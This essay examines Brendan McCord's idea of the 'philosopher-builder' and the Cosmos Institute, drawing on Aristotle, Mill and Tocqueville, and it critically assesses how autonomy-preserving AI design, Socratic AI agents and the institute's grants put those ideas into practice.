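# Brendan McCord's idea of the philosopher-builder

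## Who Brendan McCord is and why he says AI builders need philosophy

Brendan McCord is an American technology founder who chairs the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with artificial intelligence (AI) and philosophy. He argues that people who build AI systems must first study philosophy, because whoever designs such a system decides, knowingly or not, what counts as good for its users. He calls the person he wants to train a "philosopher-builder", a technologist who examines what is good for people and builds products or institutions based on the answer. Most accounts of the idea and of McCord's career come from him or his institute.

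### From the Pentagon to the Cosmos Institute

McCord holds degrees from MIT and Harvard Business School and served as a US Navy submarine officer. According to his Center for a New American Security biography, *Brendan McCord*, he then worked in a machine-learning startup and in venture capital before becoming head of machine learning at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit.

Biographies differ on how much of the Defense Department's early AI work was McCord's. Big Think's *Brendan McCord* names him as "author of its first AI strategy", though Big Think's *Cosmos Institute* page presents its material as a partnership with McCord's organization. The research institute Brookings calls him "an author" of the strategy, which suggests shared work, and the founder of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, an office meant to spread AI across the military. Modern War Institute's *Teaching Technology,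 Innovation, and Modern War at Stanford, Part 4* instead credits Lieutenant General Shanahan with founding the center. McCord certainly had a visible part in it, as the trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported on a talk in which he presented the new center and its plans for ethical principles.

McCord writes in Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism* (early 2024) that two AI startups he founded sold for $400 million. Other biographies repeat the figure without naming the companies. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Broker Acrisure Acquires Tulco's Artificial Intelligence Insurance Business* (2020) independently identifies him as the incoming president of Acrisure's technology group, but does not establish whether the Tulco deal was one of the two sales.

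The sales happened around the time his second child was born. In a 2026 question-and-answer session for the Cosmos Institute, McCord recalls trying one night to write what he believed on a single sheet of paper, and failing. He began reading philosophy for three or four hours a night. In McCord and Green's *From Philosophy to Code* (2025), an Oxford podcast interview, he says that a philosophy elective at MIT had not interested him. This time he had a question of his own: what it means to live well. His reading led to a fellowship for entrepreneurs with the Mercatus Center, a research center on whose board he sits, and then to the Cosmos Institute.

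### How the idea took shape

McCord wrote the early-2024 essay against two camps that, in his view, dominated talk about technology. He calls one of them "existential pessimism", the view that AI matters mainly because it might drive humanity extinct. One commenter on the Cosmos Institute's blog rejected both the label and the description. McCord places three overlapping movements in this camp: rationalism, longtermism and effective altruism. He thinks rationalists reduce reason to updating probabilities and maximizing the value of outcomes. Longtermists put the far future first, and effective altruists judge actions by how much good they do, however distant the people who benefit. He estimated the movements' funding at $883 million over ten years, and later revised that to about $1.5 billion.

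McCord argues that people who focus on extreme AI scenarios overlook nearer harms such as isolation, propaganda and the loss of white-collar jobs. He also fears that a central authority strong enough to control AI might manage people's needs so smoothly that they would have little use left for their freedom.

Accelerationists hold that technological progress should go as fast as possible. McCord shares their gratitude for science and markets, and their belief that the future is open, but he objects to treating progress as an end in itself. He also finds them divided over what AI is. Some see human beings as one stage in a physical process that machines may carry further, while others, including the investor Marc Andreessen, see AI as a powerful tool. McCord answers that somebody still has to decide what a tool is for, however fast technology progresses.

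The "third way" he proposed keeps the optimism, takes catastrophe seriously without making it the only concern, and prefers gradual, decentralized reform to centralized redesign. Above all, he wants both camps to ask what kind of life the technology should serve. As he describes them, they argue instead about how fast to go and how much risk to accept. The New Atlantis' *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* disputes that anyone can answer his question from a neutral standpoint.

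The Cosmos Institute opened its programs in September 2024, and Wiggers (2024) covered the opening for TechCrunch in *The Cosmos Institute, whose founding fellows include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark*. The institute's announcement listed fellowships, small grants, seminars and a new Human-Centered AI Lab at Oxford under the philosopher Philipp Koralus, all guided by the principles of reason, decentralization and human autonomy. Bi's *Introducing Cosmos* describes a commercial sister company, Cosmos Holdings, which incubates and invests in "philosophically-driven" startups. Its backers therefore stand to gain if investors and founders come to believe that philosophy makes for better companies.

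The idea of the philosopher-builder is older than the name. In the early-2024 essay, McCord wrote of "philosopher-entrepreneurs". The show notes to Infinite Loops' *Brendan McCord — AI and the Philosophy of Technology* (2024), a podcast from March of that year, list "philosophy-to-code", his phrase for turning philosophical principles into the design of software, as the American founders turned them into law. On 14 December 2024, the investor Joe Lonsdale released an interview with McCord, *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?* (2024), whose full title includes the words "Training 'Philosopher Builders'" and which has a chapter on why such people are needed. Cosmos Institute's essay *The Philosopher-Builder* followed in July 2025. McCord writes in Cosmos Institute's *A Letter, Year End 2025* (2025) that "we named" the archetype in July, but that is the date of the essay that set it out,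 seven months after the term had appeared in public.

### The argument

McCord does not number his premises, but the July 2025 essay, read with the interviews around it, yields an argument in five steps:

1. Design choices contain judgments about what is good for people. To decide what a system should produce more of is to rank some human goods above others.
2. Builders who do not examine these judgments make them anyway. They inherit their answers from metrics, from the market and from their peers.
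3. AI raises the stakes because it can do people's thinking for them. McCord does not much mind being a bad navigator, he told Green, but he believes that people who hand over decisions about their own goals lose the ability to make them.
4. Builders of AI must therefore examine the ends they serve. They can get away with skipping the question when they design a sign-up page, but not when they shape how people reason.
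5. Philosophy is how to do it. Only philosophy, McCord wrote in the early-2024 essay, frees people from the dogmas behind their judgments.

His clearest example of a hidden judgment is that a builder who optimizes for human preference scores treats people's immediate wants as what is genuinely good for them. These scores come from preference training, a common way of shaping chatbots, in which people compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they like better. Developers then fit a second program, called a reward model, that gives each answer a score *r* so that the scores predict people's choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores.

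Suppose a student asks for help with an essay. Answer A is a finished essay, and answer B is a question about what the student wants to argue. If eight people in ten prefer A, the formula puts A's score about 1.4 points above B's, and training pushes the chatbot toward writing essays for students. The calculation doesn't include whether the student will write better next month. Somebody decided to measure an answer's quality by people's immediate choices, and that was a decision about education, even if it looked like a statistical one.

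Two fair objections do little to weaken McCord's point. The first is that developers may use preference scores because they are easy to collect, without believing that the scores capture what is good, much as a school can rely on exam marks while knowing what exams miss. But a system trained on a convenient proxy still behaves as if the proxy were the goal. The second is that the scores don't have to record immediate wants, since developers can ask raters which answer would leave the student better off in a year. But choosing that question is exactly the kind of judgment McCord is talking about. His claim that "every technical framework embeds a moral one" is probably too strong, since it is hard to see what view of the good life a file-compression scheme would contain. The claim does hold for the choice of what an AI system should maximize, and this is the best supported part of the argument.

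The claim that builders inherit their answers from their surroundings is about how an industry behaves, and McCord supports it mainly with his own observations. He contrasts the present with an earlier Silicon Valley in which Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak asked what kind of creative life a personal computer should make possible. The story is plausible, but he offers no survey of what builders thought then or think now. His year-end letter also complicates it, because it describes builders who still ask such questions. He reports that at the institute's 2025 seminars, the people most anxious about preserving human judgment were often the ones building the AI systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told McCord that he writes down his own thinking before he consults any AI.

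Money may be stopping them from acting on it. McCord told Green about a fellow of the institute who had led a research team at OpenAI and wanted to study how machines could help people cultivate virtue. McCord said this is "not a question that you can really make a case for" in terms of the business model. If money is the obstacle, a builder who studies philosophy could still face it.

Few people now dispute that AI can do people's thinking for them, but it is still unclear what happens to those who let it. McCord's evidence on this is illustrative. He mentions the "Claude boys", a 2024 joke about teenagers who let Anthropic's chatbot Claude run their lives, and says some people then started doing so in earnest. In his year-end letter he admits that he too has accepted an AI's first draft too readily. He also told Green that AI systems mediate 20% of waking human life, but gave no source.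 This evidence is reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

If design choices carry judgments about the good, and the stakes are high, then builders have a modest duty to know what they are choosing. It does not follow that builders alone should decide, since customers, voters and regulators have some claim to do so too. McCord leans toward the builders. In the 2026 question-and-answer session, he dismissed the European Union's AI Act as a barrier that only the largest companies can afford to cross, and said it is more productive to focus on what people build, fund and teach than on regulation. A reader can accept the duty without sharing this political view.

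### Franklin as the model

McCord cites Benjamin Franklin as proof that one person can join philosophy to building. Franklin invented the lightning rod and bifocals, and he also led a weekly discussion club, the Junto, and tested himself against a list of thirteen virtues. McCord is most interested in the institutions Franklin built. His subscription library let ordinary people pool their money for books, which McCord says broke the hold of clergy and aristocrats over learning. Franklin also trained and equipped printers across the colonies so that no single authority could silence a controversial idea. He left £2,000 that, according to McCord, nobody could touch for 100 years, and that eventually grew into millions for vocational education. McCord links the library to the conviction that knowledge should live outside authority, the printers to the conviction that dissent needs its own channels,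 and the bequest to the conviction that later generations may be wiser than one's own.

Franklin's own writings support the outline of McCord's account but not every detail. In his *Autobiography*, Franklin describes the library and says he supplied a printer in Charleston with a press and type in return for a third of the profits, so the network was a business as well as a cause. His bequest was long-term, as McCord says, but the money was to be lent out from the start. His will gave £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for loans to young tradesmen. The cities were to spend part of the proceeds after 100 years and let the rest grow for another hundred.

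Even with the history corrected, Franklin's example shows only that someone can be both a philosopher and a builder. McCord chose him because he fits, and a man that gifted might have founded a library without the thirteen virtues. The claim that builders should use philosophy to examine their goals needs evidence that studying it changes what people build. One test would be to compare the products of builders who had studied philosophy with those of similar builders who had not.

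McCord's own account offers some evidence that ideas influence builders. He suggests that effective altruism may be the most practically influential academic theory since Marxism. If he is right, philosophy can redirect careers and large sums of money, including toward conclusions he thinks mistaken. His evidence for his own program is weaker. Researchers told him that the idea of the philosopher-builder had changed how they thought about their careers, but the founders who wrote to him said they had found language for what they were already trying to do, which suggests that the idea described their aims more than it changed them. He also concedes in the year-end letter that principles such as autonomy do not translate easily into software design, and that the judgment to build well comes only from practice.

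## What builders are asked to learn from Aristotle, Mill and Tocqueville

McCord calls the Cosmos Institute's three principles, human autonomy, decentralization and truth-seeking, its pillars. In 2024 the institute called truth-seeking "reason". He takes the principles mostly from older writers. Aristotle gives him an account of what tools are for, John Stuart Mill a case for letting people think and choose for themselves, and Alexis de Tocqueville a warning about citizens who stop doing so. The institute brought the three writers together in the essay *In Defense of Self-Direction*. Cosmos Institute's *Content Highlights* gives its subtitle as "Tocqueville, Aristotle, and Mill on human autonomy".

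McCord uses "autonomy" to mean the ability to deliberate about one's own goals and pursue them without coercion. Cosmos Institute's *On Western Dynamism* describes it as a "cultivated capacity", so a person can be free from coercion and still lack it.

### Aristotle on tools and the good life

Aristotle opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* by observing that every craft aims at some good, and that crafts form chains. People make bridles so that others can ride, and cavalrymen ride to win battles. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would never end and desire would be pointless. Aristotle concludes that they must want something for its own sake, which he calls *eudaimonia*, usually translated as happiness or flourishing. People want wealth and flutes only for their use, and honor and pleasure partly for themselves, but they never want happiness as a means to anything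 else. He then argues that happiness is the activity of exercising human reason well over a whole life. It also requires resources, since a person without friends or money will find it hard to do anything fine.

McCord applied this to AI at the Lyceum Project, a conference in Athens on 20 June 2024. More than 440 people attended, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI Ethics Conference in Athens Inspired by Aristotle's Philosophy*. The hosts, Josiah Ober of Stanford and John Tasioulas of Oxford, had written a white paper for the conference. They argue that Aristotle offers the most compelling framework for AI ethics, and that nobody has to start from scratch (Institute for Ethics in AI, 2024).

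In *Tool or Tyrant*, the text of his remarks, McCord accepts the hosts' description of AI as an "intelligent tool". From this he concludes that if living well consists of activities such as reasoning, making things and being a friend, no machine can give anyone a good life, just as nobody can get fit by watching someone else run. AI can only be equipment for such a life.

This follows if Aristotle is right that happiness is an activity, and it would hold however capable AI became. But while Aristotle's distinction helps a builder see the right question to ask about a task, it doesn't settle the answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a letter of condolence. If writing the letter is part of being a friend, the chatbot has taken over something the user should have done, but if it is paperwork, the chatbot has freed an hour for a visit.

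McCord also needs the premise that relying on tools makes people vulnerable. He cites Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory, and adds that even an automatic toilet flusher removes a tiny act of virtue. But few people would now give up books for a better memory. McCord presents these as trade-offs and doesn't conclude that people should avoid such tools. He worries about AI in particular because it talks and creates as people do, which makes it easy to forget that it is a tool.

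McCord disagrees with Aristotle about the role of law. At the end of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that argument alone will not make most people good, so the laws must train them from childhood. McCord admits that Aristotle wanted law to enforce virtue, but offers what he calls a liberal corrective. Free markets and individual rights brought modern medicine, wide access to creative works and far more leisure, and he thinks that both Aristotle and the conference hosts undervalue them. He could have strengthened this point by noting that Aristotle counted slaves among a household's tools, and wrote in the *Politics* that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

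McCord thinks liberalism also needs correction from Aristotle, because a society that only protects choice has no basis for objecting to a life of passively satisfied preferences.

In Aristotle's scheme, lawmakers formed citizens' habits, so taking law out leaves that role unfilled. McCord believes that the tools people use every day now do much to shape those habits, which gives builders part of the lawmaker's role without an election. Users can abandon a tool more easily than citizens can escape a law, but this matters little when a school or an employer requires the tool.

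McCord also differs subtly from Aristotle on what people should deliberate about. Aristotle says that people deliberate about how to reach their ends, as a doctor considers how to heal a patient and not whether to, though scholars dispute how strictly he meant this. McCord's idea that people should deliberate about the ends themselves owes at least as much to Mill as to Aristotle.

### Mill on dissent and practice

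The second chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends free discussion with four arguments, which the Columbia law professor Blasi (2024) quotes at length in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?* First, a silenced opinion may be true, and whoever denies this claims to be infallible. Second, even a false opinion often contains part of the truth. Third, a true opinion that nobody contests becomes a prejudice, because people forget the reasons for it. Fourth, they may also forget what it means, so that it no longer affects how they live. McCord's pillar of truth-seeking, inquiry that stays open to correction, is close to a summary of this chapter.

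The third chapter of *On Liberty* supports the pillar of autonomy. Mill writes that people exercise perception, judgment and moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers grow with use, as muscles do. Someone who follows a custom only because it is the custom gets no practice in using them.

McCord relies on this passage in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein proposes "Choice Engines", AI systems that steer people toward what they would choose if well informed and unbiased, while leaving every option open. As McCord reports it, Sunstein's argument is that Mill wanted people to choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best, and that AI weakens this case by having better information. McCord answers that Mill also valued choosing because it makes people better at choosing, and better information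 doesn't weaken that reason. A woman who accepts an engine's advice on a car may get a better car than she would have picked. If she does the same with every large decision for ten years, she keeps the right to refuse the advice but loses the judgment she would need to refuse it well. McCord says that she gains agency, the power to get what she wants, but loses autonomy, the power to decide what is worth wanting.

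McCord cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students with ChatGPT did 48% better on practice work but 17% worse on a later exam without it. The result supports Mill on learners, but it doesn't show that adults lose judgment they already have, as the woman with the car is supposed to. McCord also leaves out a result that would have helped his case. Other students in the experiment used a version of the chatbot designed to give hints instead of answers, which largely removed the harm.

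The comparison with muscles has a weakness. Clarke (2006), in *The Self-Development Argument for Individual Freedom*, argues that defending freedom as a means to self-development yields either a qualified case for freedom or a circular one. If the aim is to improve the car buyer's judgment, a strict teacher who made her compare ten cars might do more for it than leaving her alone, so the argument supports practice and only sometimes freedom. If only freely chosen practice counts as growth, the argument is circular because it already assumes that freedom is valuable. Mill accepted part of the first conclusion, since he wanted the state to require that children receive an education. A builder who follows him will therefore have to decide how much effort to demand of users who would rather have the answer.

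Mill and McCord also argue from different foundations. Mill called himself a utilitarian and defended liberty by its effects on human well-being. Blasi points out that Mill never uses the word "autonomy" in *On Liberty*, though *Mill on Autonomy* argues that his talk of spontaneity, individuality and originality comes close to the idea.

The difference matters when Blasi asks whether Mill's argument still holds in an age of digital persuasion. Companies that sell advertising now choose much of what people read based on what gets clicks. Propagandists can drown out opponents without answering their arguments, and readers can more easily avoid whatever might change their minds. All this may leave people's opinions less their own. Blasi thinks Mill's argument still holds because it rests on consequences, so a loss of independence is a harm to be weighed against gains such as new voices and easier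 access to knowledge. If Mill had defended free discussion on the ground that people author their own opinions, the same loss would have counted directly against his argument.

McCord does argue from autonomy, so he can't just adopt Blasi's defense. He can reply that if people's opinions are becoming less their own, builders should make tools that help them think independently. But that is a plan to repair public discussion, and this implies that discussion today may not deserve all of Mill's confidence. Mill also wanted people to hear objections from someone who actually believes them. That standard will be hard for AI to meet, because a chatbot that argues the other side on request is at best a substitute for such a person.

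### Tocqueville on comfort and self-government

Tocqueville visited the United States in 1831 and published *Democracy in America* in two volumes, in 1835 and 1840. He thought that equality frees people from lords but also cuts them off from one another. Each person withdraws into a small circle of family and friends, feels weak beside the mass of fellow citizens, and looks to the state for help. Near the end of the second volume, he imagines that this could lead to a mild, far-seeing power that provides for people's needs, manages their affairs and keeps them in permanent childhood. Readers usually call this soft despotism. Citizens under it still vote, and they console themselves that they chose their guardians.

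Tocqueville thought the remedy was practice in local affairs. A farmer may care little about the fate of the nation, but if the town proposes to run a road past the end of his land, he sees at once how public business affects his own. He goes to the meeting, has to persuade his neighbors, and learns that he can get things done with them. Each success makes him more willing to try again. Tocqueville compared town government to a primary school for freedom, and thought people learned the same lesson from juries and voluntary associations.

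In Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine*, McCord argues that AI could bring about soft despotism much faster and combine it with Tocqueville's other great fear, the pressure of majority opinion. He invents a journalist, Elena, who first uses an AI assistant to summarize documents and later lets it find her angle. She writes faster than ever, but her rivals consult the same system, so they all arrive at the same view and nobody writes the story that would have challenged it.

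McCord considers the objection that teachers and parents also shape how people think. He answers that a good teacher prepares students to set their own questions, while a tutelary power would let people depend on it forever. Builders should therefore make tools that leave users more capable. This is the most usable idea he takes from the three thinkers, because someone could test it by taking the tool away and seeing what the user can do.

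Still, it isn't quite what Tocqueville recommended. The farmer learned self-government by working with people he had not chosen and could not ignore. A person alone with an excellent AI tutor might reason better every month without ever having to win over a neighbor. McCord recognizes this gap and says that the AI age needs new institutions, which don't exist yet, as well as new tools. Tocqueville is therefore a better guide to the pillar of decentralization, which means spreading power and decisions among many people and institutions, than to chatbot design.

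Halikias, a scholar at Princeton, finds soft despotism in Tocqueville's accounts of the state, public opinion and the market economy. This reading supports McCord where he applies the idea to commercial products, but it fits poorly with his confidence in markets as a safeguard.

*Working at the Same Time to Animate and to Restrain* (Ballingall, 2019) raises a deeper difficulty by showing how much weight Tocqueville gave to moral and religious authority. Tocqueville thought that nobody can examine every belief personally, and that people who try exhaust themselves, then drift into the majority's opinions while believing they reached them on their own. He therefore held that free people should accept some beliefs on trust, above all about God and their duties to others. He called this a "salutary servitude" because it leaves the mind free to use its strength elsewhere. On Ballingall's reading,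 vanity about their own reason makes people helpless, and modesty gives them the confidence to act.

Ballingall quotes Tocqueville saying this repeatedly and at length, so it is hard to treat as a side issue. McCord comes close to this view when he writes that people must revere what they inherit as well as remake it, and that no builder can tell users what their lives are for. But none of the three pillars fills the role that Tocqueville gave to religion. This omission matters in practice because, if Tocqueville was right, an AI system that pressed its users to question everything would wear them out, and they would fall back on majority opinion.

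One reader of *In Defense of Self-Direction* raised a secular version of the same problem on the Cosmos Institute blog. The reader wrote that modern life depends on specialists in medicine, technology and other fields, so people can learn autonomy in only a few niches. McCord accepts delegating some tasks, such as navigation, but he has not yet given a rule for which decisions people can safely hand over.

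### Can the pillars claim to be more than one moral outlook?

McCord claims a special standing for the pillars, though he doesn't pretend they are new. Readers challenged that claim in his 2026 question-and-answer session, published by Cosmos Institute as *Can Old Ideas Survive the AI Age?*. One of them, Turner Halle, pointed out that China's AI strategy is also explicit and philosophical and just starts from different premises. He asked why anyone should then see the institute's values as more than a well-packaged preference.

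McCord replied that the pillars are conditions for holding any moral view. He argues that a moral framework has legitimate force over a person only if that person can genuinely endorse it, which takes autonomy. Even utilitarians, who rank total welfare above individual judgment, have to use their own judgment to become utilitarians. Truth-seeking matters because people who suppress criticism can't find out they are wrong. Decentralization follows because no person or committee knows enough to decide what is good for everyone, and spreading decisions out keeps one mistake from affecting everyone.

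He then raised two hard cases himself. In the Ash'ari school of Islamic theology, God's command makes an act right, regardless of what human reason concludes. McCord answered that a person who freely chooses to submit differs in kind from one who never had the choice. An Ash'ari theologian could agree and still deny that the choice makes the command binding. They disagree about McCord's first premise, a liberal one, that moral authority depends on endorsement.

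In the other case, a collectivist says that social harmony comes first because no individual life goes well in a broken society. McCord called this partly right, but added that unless people can help judge the terms of the social order, others are imposing harmony on them. This is a good reply to a collectivist who wants citizens to help shape their society, but it doesn't answer one who thinks wise rulers can do it for them.

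Even where the argument works, it proves less than McCord needs. To endorse a religion or a philosophy, a person needs some ability to reflect and some freedom to say no. The institute promotes a lifelong habit of examining one's own goals, which is far more than endorsement requires. A nun who thought hard at twenty and has obeyed her superior ever since holds a moral view, but she does not fit McCord's ideal.

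Readers can also accept some of the pillars without accepting the others. The case for truth-seeking should appeal to anyone who cares whether their beliefs are true, including many people who reject liberalism. The case for decentralization is weaker. People hold moral views under highly centralized governments, so decentralization can't be a condition for having them, and McCord says he would take seriously any evidence that it produced worse outcomes in a field he cares about. Decentralization is therefore a policy he has reasons to favor. On China, he thinks a system that shuts out self-correction is brittle, but he calls this "a bet, not a proof".

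Another defense appears in *AI*, a paper for the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship, which summarizes McCord as saying that the West's rival traditions, from heroic warrior cultures through Greek philosophy to biblical piety, all affirm the individual's sovereignty in pursuing excellence. If so, the pillars would at least be common ground in the West, though that wouldn't answer Halle's question about China. The claim is doubtful even for the West, since by McCord's own account Aristotle wanted the law to enforce virtue.

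Asked in the same session about US-China relations, McCord said that political communities should be able to develop AI in line with their own forms of life. He then asked what happens when a community's form of life includes suppressing its citizens' autonomy, and admitted that the pillars can conflict. He suggested protecting the associations and local bodies between the individual and the state, but a government that suppresses its citizens is likely to target these first.

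McCord's reply shows that the pillars leave room for more ways of life than most moral doctrines do. They are still not neutral, as he partly accepts when he calls them "substantive commitments" and says that it would be too strong to present them as a final doctrine for every civilization. A builder who designs for autonomy is promoting a particular moral view and ought to tell users so.

### How the institute teaches

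The teaching happens mostly through reading and conversation. The Cosmos Institute says that in 2025 it ran 14 seminars with partners including Oxford and the Aspen Institute, supported 16 fellows and published summer and winter reading lists. It has also run an essay prize, whose results appear in its *Tocqueville and Technology*. McCord co-teaches a graduate seminar on AI and philosophy at Oxford.

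In *Reflections from Aspen Institute's Socrates Seminar*, Kim gives the syllabus of a three-day course that McCord moderated. Kim took part and works with the institute. The first day covered the pillars, with readings from Immanuel Kant and Tocqueville for autonomy, Mill's second chapter for truth-seeking, and the economist Friedrich Hayek for decentralization. Hayek argued that progress depends on knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no central authority could collect. On the second day the group read opponents, chiefly the philosopher Nick Bostrom on technologies that could destroy civilization and Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster progress. The third day covered how to turn principles into institutions and software, including Philipp Koralus's proposal for AI that asks users Socratic questions.

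Participants thus read the other side's own arguments, although Kim's account lists Bostrom under "Doomsayers". The readings did not include Aristotle. Three days is a short time, but the omission is surprising in a program that takes its idea of flourishing mainly from him. Without him, the builders' guidance on what to protect came from Kant and the liberals.

McCord doesn't think reading is enough. He also insists on practice, taking from Adam Smith the idea that people become good thinkers by doing the thinking, "badly at first, then less badly". Aristotle had made a similar claim about virtue, that people become just by acting justly, as they become builders by building. If that is right, a seminar can give engineers better questions, but they will learn to answer them at work, on products with deadlines and customers. McCord expects philosopher-builders to need months of intensive training,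 in a format the institute has yet to work out.

McCord also wants the difficult reading to deter some people, because he thinks those who persist are the most likely to build something different. This may be a sensible way to choose students, but it will make the effect of the teaching hard to measure, since the graduates would have been unusual anyway. His own formation owed little to any course. In the 2026 session he credited his parents' household, fatherhood and 610 days underwater in a submarine, where a mistake could kill someone. He said the best formation is often a by-product that nobody can engineer directly.

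## How the ideal is meant to change engineering choices

Builders who have read philosophy still have to turn it into software. McCord likens this work, philosophy-to-code, to the American founders' writing of principles into law. The comparison is weaker on durability, because courts interpret a constitution and amending one is usually slow, while a company can change its software overnight and drop a principle whenever it wants.

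### From a commitment to a feature

McCord's July 2025 essay for the Cosmos Institute implies a philosophy-to-code method but doesn't set it out. The builder states a moral commitment, derives a design goal from it, chooses features and measures to serve the goal, and revises all of this as results come in. McCord wants builders' commitments "constantly examined and refined".

His first case is an AI assistant. The builder is committed to users' autonomy, so he designs the assistant to make them better at reflecting and choosing, whereas an ordinary assistant might be designed to keep them talking. McCord does not address the harder problem of how to engineer this. If a user asks whether to take a job in another city, a builder who follows McCord might have the assistant ask what the user wants from the next five years, explain how each option would serve that, and leave the decision open.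 The builder could measure success by asking users a month later whether they can explain their decision and still stand by it.

That measure takes far more work than timing a session, and it is less reliable, since people are good at justifying what they have already done. It is also hard to know how to revise the design. If half the users skip the opening question, the builder may have worded it badly, or those users may have already thought the move through and only wanted to know about rents. In the second case, forcing them to reflect would override their choice in the name of autonomy. People at Cosmos Institute's first symposium ran into the same difficulty, and *What will you build for?*, the institute's report on the event, leaves open how to serve what people want to want without becoming paternalistic.

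The second case is a software tutor meant to help students think independently and seek the truth, with test scores only a means to that end. McCord still wants the tutor to raise scores quickly, because passing exams clears hurdles and frees time for deeper inquiry and for building character. Once a student could pass, his tutor would move on to something harder to grade, whereas a tutor designed to maximize scores would keep drilling. The builder could treat the exam as a threshold, then give students an unfamiliar problem to solve without the tutor. There is no such test for character, and a team under pressure will probably focus on test scores because it can measure them.

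The two cases support McCord's admission, in his year-end letter for the Cosmos Institute, that such principles "don't map easily" onto architecture choices. A commitment to autonomy rules out some designs, such as an assistant that hides alternatives, but allows many others. Two builders who shared that commitment could make opposite products, one that questions its users and one that stays out of their way.

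### Notion, Substack and the Bloomberg terminal

McCord argues that moral clarity also creates market opportunities, and cites three products as evidence. Notion, an app for notes and shared documents, lets users build pages from movable blocks, and he says it thrives by helping them organize their thoughts without maximizing their time in the app. Substack, a newsletter platform, lets writers take their subscriber lists with them if they leave. The Bloomberg terminal, a data service for financial traders, fills its screens with information because traders pay for help making good decisions.

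The business model explains most of this. All three companies earn their money mainly from subscriptions, in Substack's case by taking a share of what readers pay writers, so they gain little from an extra hour of use, unlike companies that sell advertising. Traders would want dense screens whatever Bloomberg's founders believed about the good life, and McCord's own account of the terminal is about what customers pay for. He doesn't quote a founder's philosophy for any of the three companies.

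Substack is McCord's best example. Companies usually make it hard for customers to leave, but Substack makes it easy by letting writers take their subscriber lists with them. This also attracts writers who are afraid of being trapped, so the feature has a commercial explanation as well. A company that kept such a feature after it began losing money on it would be stronger evidence that the ideal had shaped the design.

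Philosophy may still matter earlier, when founders choose how to make money. A founder who dislikes products that compete for attention can decide to sell subscriptions, and the revenue then supports that commitment. McCord seems to recognise this, since he told Green that business models "drive so much of the behaviour" he wants researchers to escape (McCord and Green). Subscriptions are no guarantee, though, because the developers of the leading chatbots sell them too and still train the chatbots on people's immediate preferences.

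### Koralus's alternative to nudging

The most developed piece of philosophy-to-code comes from Philipp Koralus's lab at Oxford. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) starts from a dilemma. Modern life presents people with more decisions than they can handle, so those who refuse AI's help may become ineffective, which Koralus calls a loss of agency. Those who accept it may be steered by someone else's priorities, which he calls a loss of autonomy, meaning ownership of one's judgments. Cosmos Institute grants to Oxford supported the work.

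A nudge makes people more likely to choose what is good for them without removing any option, as when an employer enrolls staff in a pension plan but lets them opt out. Sunstein, who extends the idea to AI "Choice Engines," argues that nudges are inevitable because every choice is framed in some way. Koralus replies that framing makes little difference to many choices, and that some framing effects shrink with experience. He also denies that a default nobody planned is equivalent to one an official designed, because treating them as equivalent would mean counting uncharted rainforest as garden architecture.

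His main objection is that nudges can hinder learning. For much of the twentieth century, many employers provided pensions that required almost no decisions, so employees could sensibly ignore retirement planning. When the system changed, that habit became costly. Automatic enrollment helps people who never learned to plan, but it also gives the next generation less reason to learn, and the funds it puts them in may not suit the economy they retire into. Every nudge relies on someone's model of how the world works now. If AI applied such a model to most decisions, people would have fewer chances to find out that it was wrong.

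AI would also make nudges harder to contest. Everyone sees the same warning label on a bottle of soda and can argue about it. If an AI system gives each person a different prompt, people have no shared experience to complain about. Sunstein says that officials owe citizens transparency, so Koralus concludes that personalized nudges fail that standard.

Koralus takes his alternative from Socrates. Suppose someone believes that knowledge is justified true belief. A friend asks her about a man who checks his watch at noon and sees that it shows noon, not realizing that it is broken. His belief is true, and he has a good reason for it, but most people would say he doesn't know the time. The believer may well give up the definition in response to her friend's question, but she does so by judging the case for herself.

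Koralus describes the aim of such questioning as "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for asking. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering an appropriate range of further questions. People should respond to the questions that come up, but they don't have to work through them all, which would be paralyzing. For example, a hurried customer might order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, as she would have done after long thought. If the delivery app displays a question about whether she has seen what is most popular today, fear of missing out may change her order. The question would then have moved her away from a judgment that would have survived reflection, so influence can be harmful even when it is phrased as a question.

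Koralus wants an agent that works like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions on a topic but doesn't push them toward an answer. The agent would draw on "inquiry complexes", structured sets of questions that a community of truth-seekers thinks a judgment should be able to withstand. A patient choosing between surgery and drugs would be asked the questions that experienced doctors and other patients consider important, and then decide. Koralus adds that users should own and control their agents, that privacy should be strong enough to protect freedom of thought, and that suppliers of agents and question sets should compete.

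Choosing the questions is still a form of influence. Koralus concedes that a tutor's own opinion guides which questions the student explores. An agent that asked the patient about the risks of surgery but not those of the drugs could steer her without saying anything false. Koralus requires the agent itself to seek the truth, but a patient can't easily check that it does. Competition and ownership would help, but they would not restore the shared experience that he finds missing from personalized nudges, because his agents would be highly personalized too. One clear advantage of his proposal over nudging is that people can more easily reject a question they see than a default they never notice.

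Koralus reports no prototype or trial. The closest evidence comes from Bastani and colleagues' experiment with a hint-giving chatbot, but that involved schoolwork with correct answers, which is quite different from deciding how to live.

### What the grants have produced

The Cosmos Institute funds prototypes through small, quick grants. According to its *Cosmos Grants*, builders typically receive up to $10,000 and have 90 days to make something that works. The program has moved toward engineering. *Announcing Cosmos Grants* presented the first cohort in 2024, and about half of the 19 projects were essays, lectures, interviews and similar work. Nearly all of the 80 projects in the 2026 cohort are software, benchmarks or experiments.

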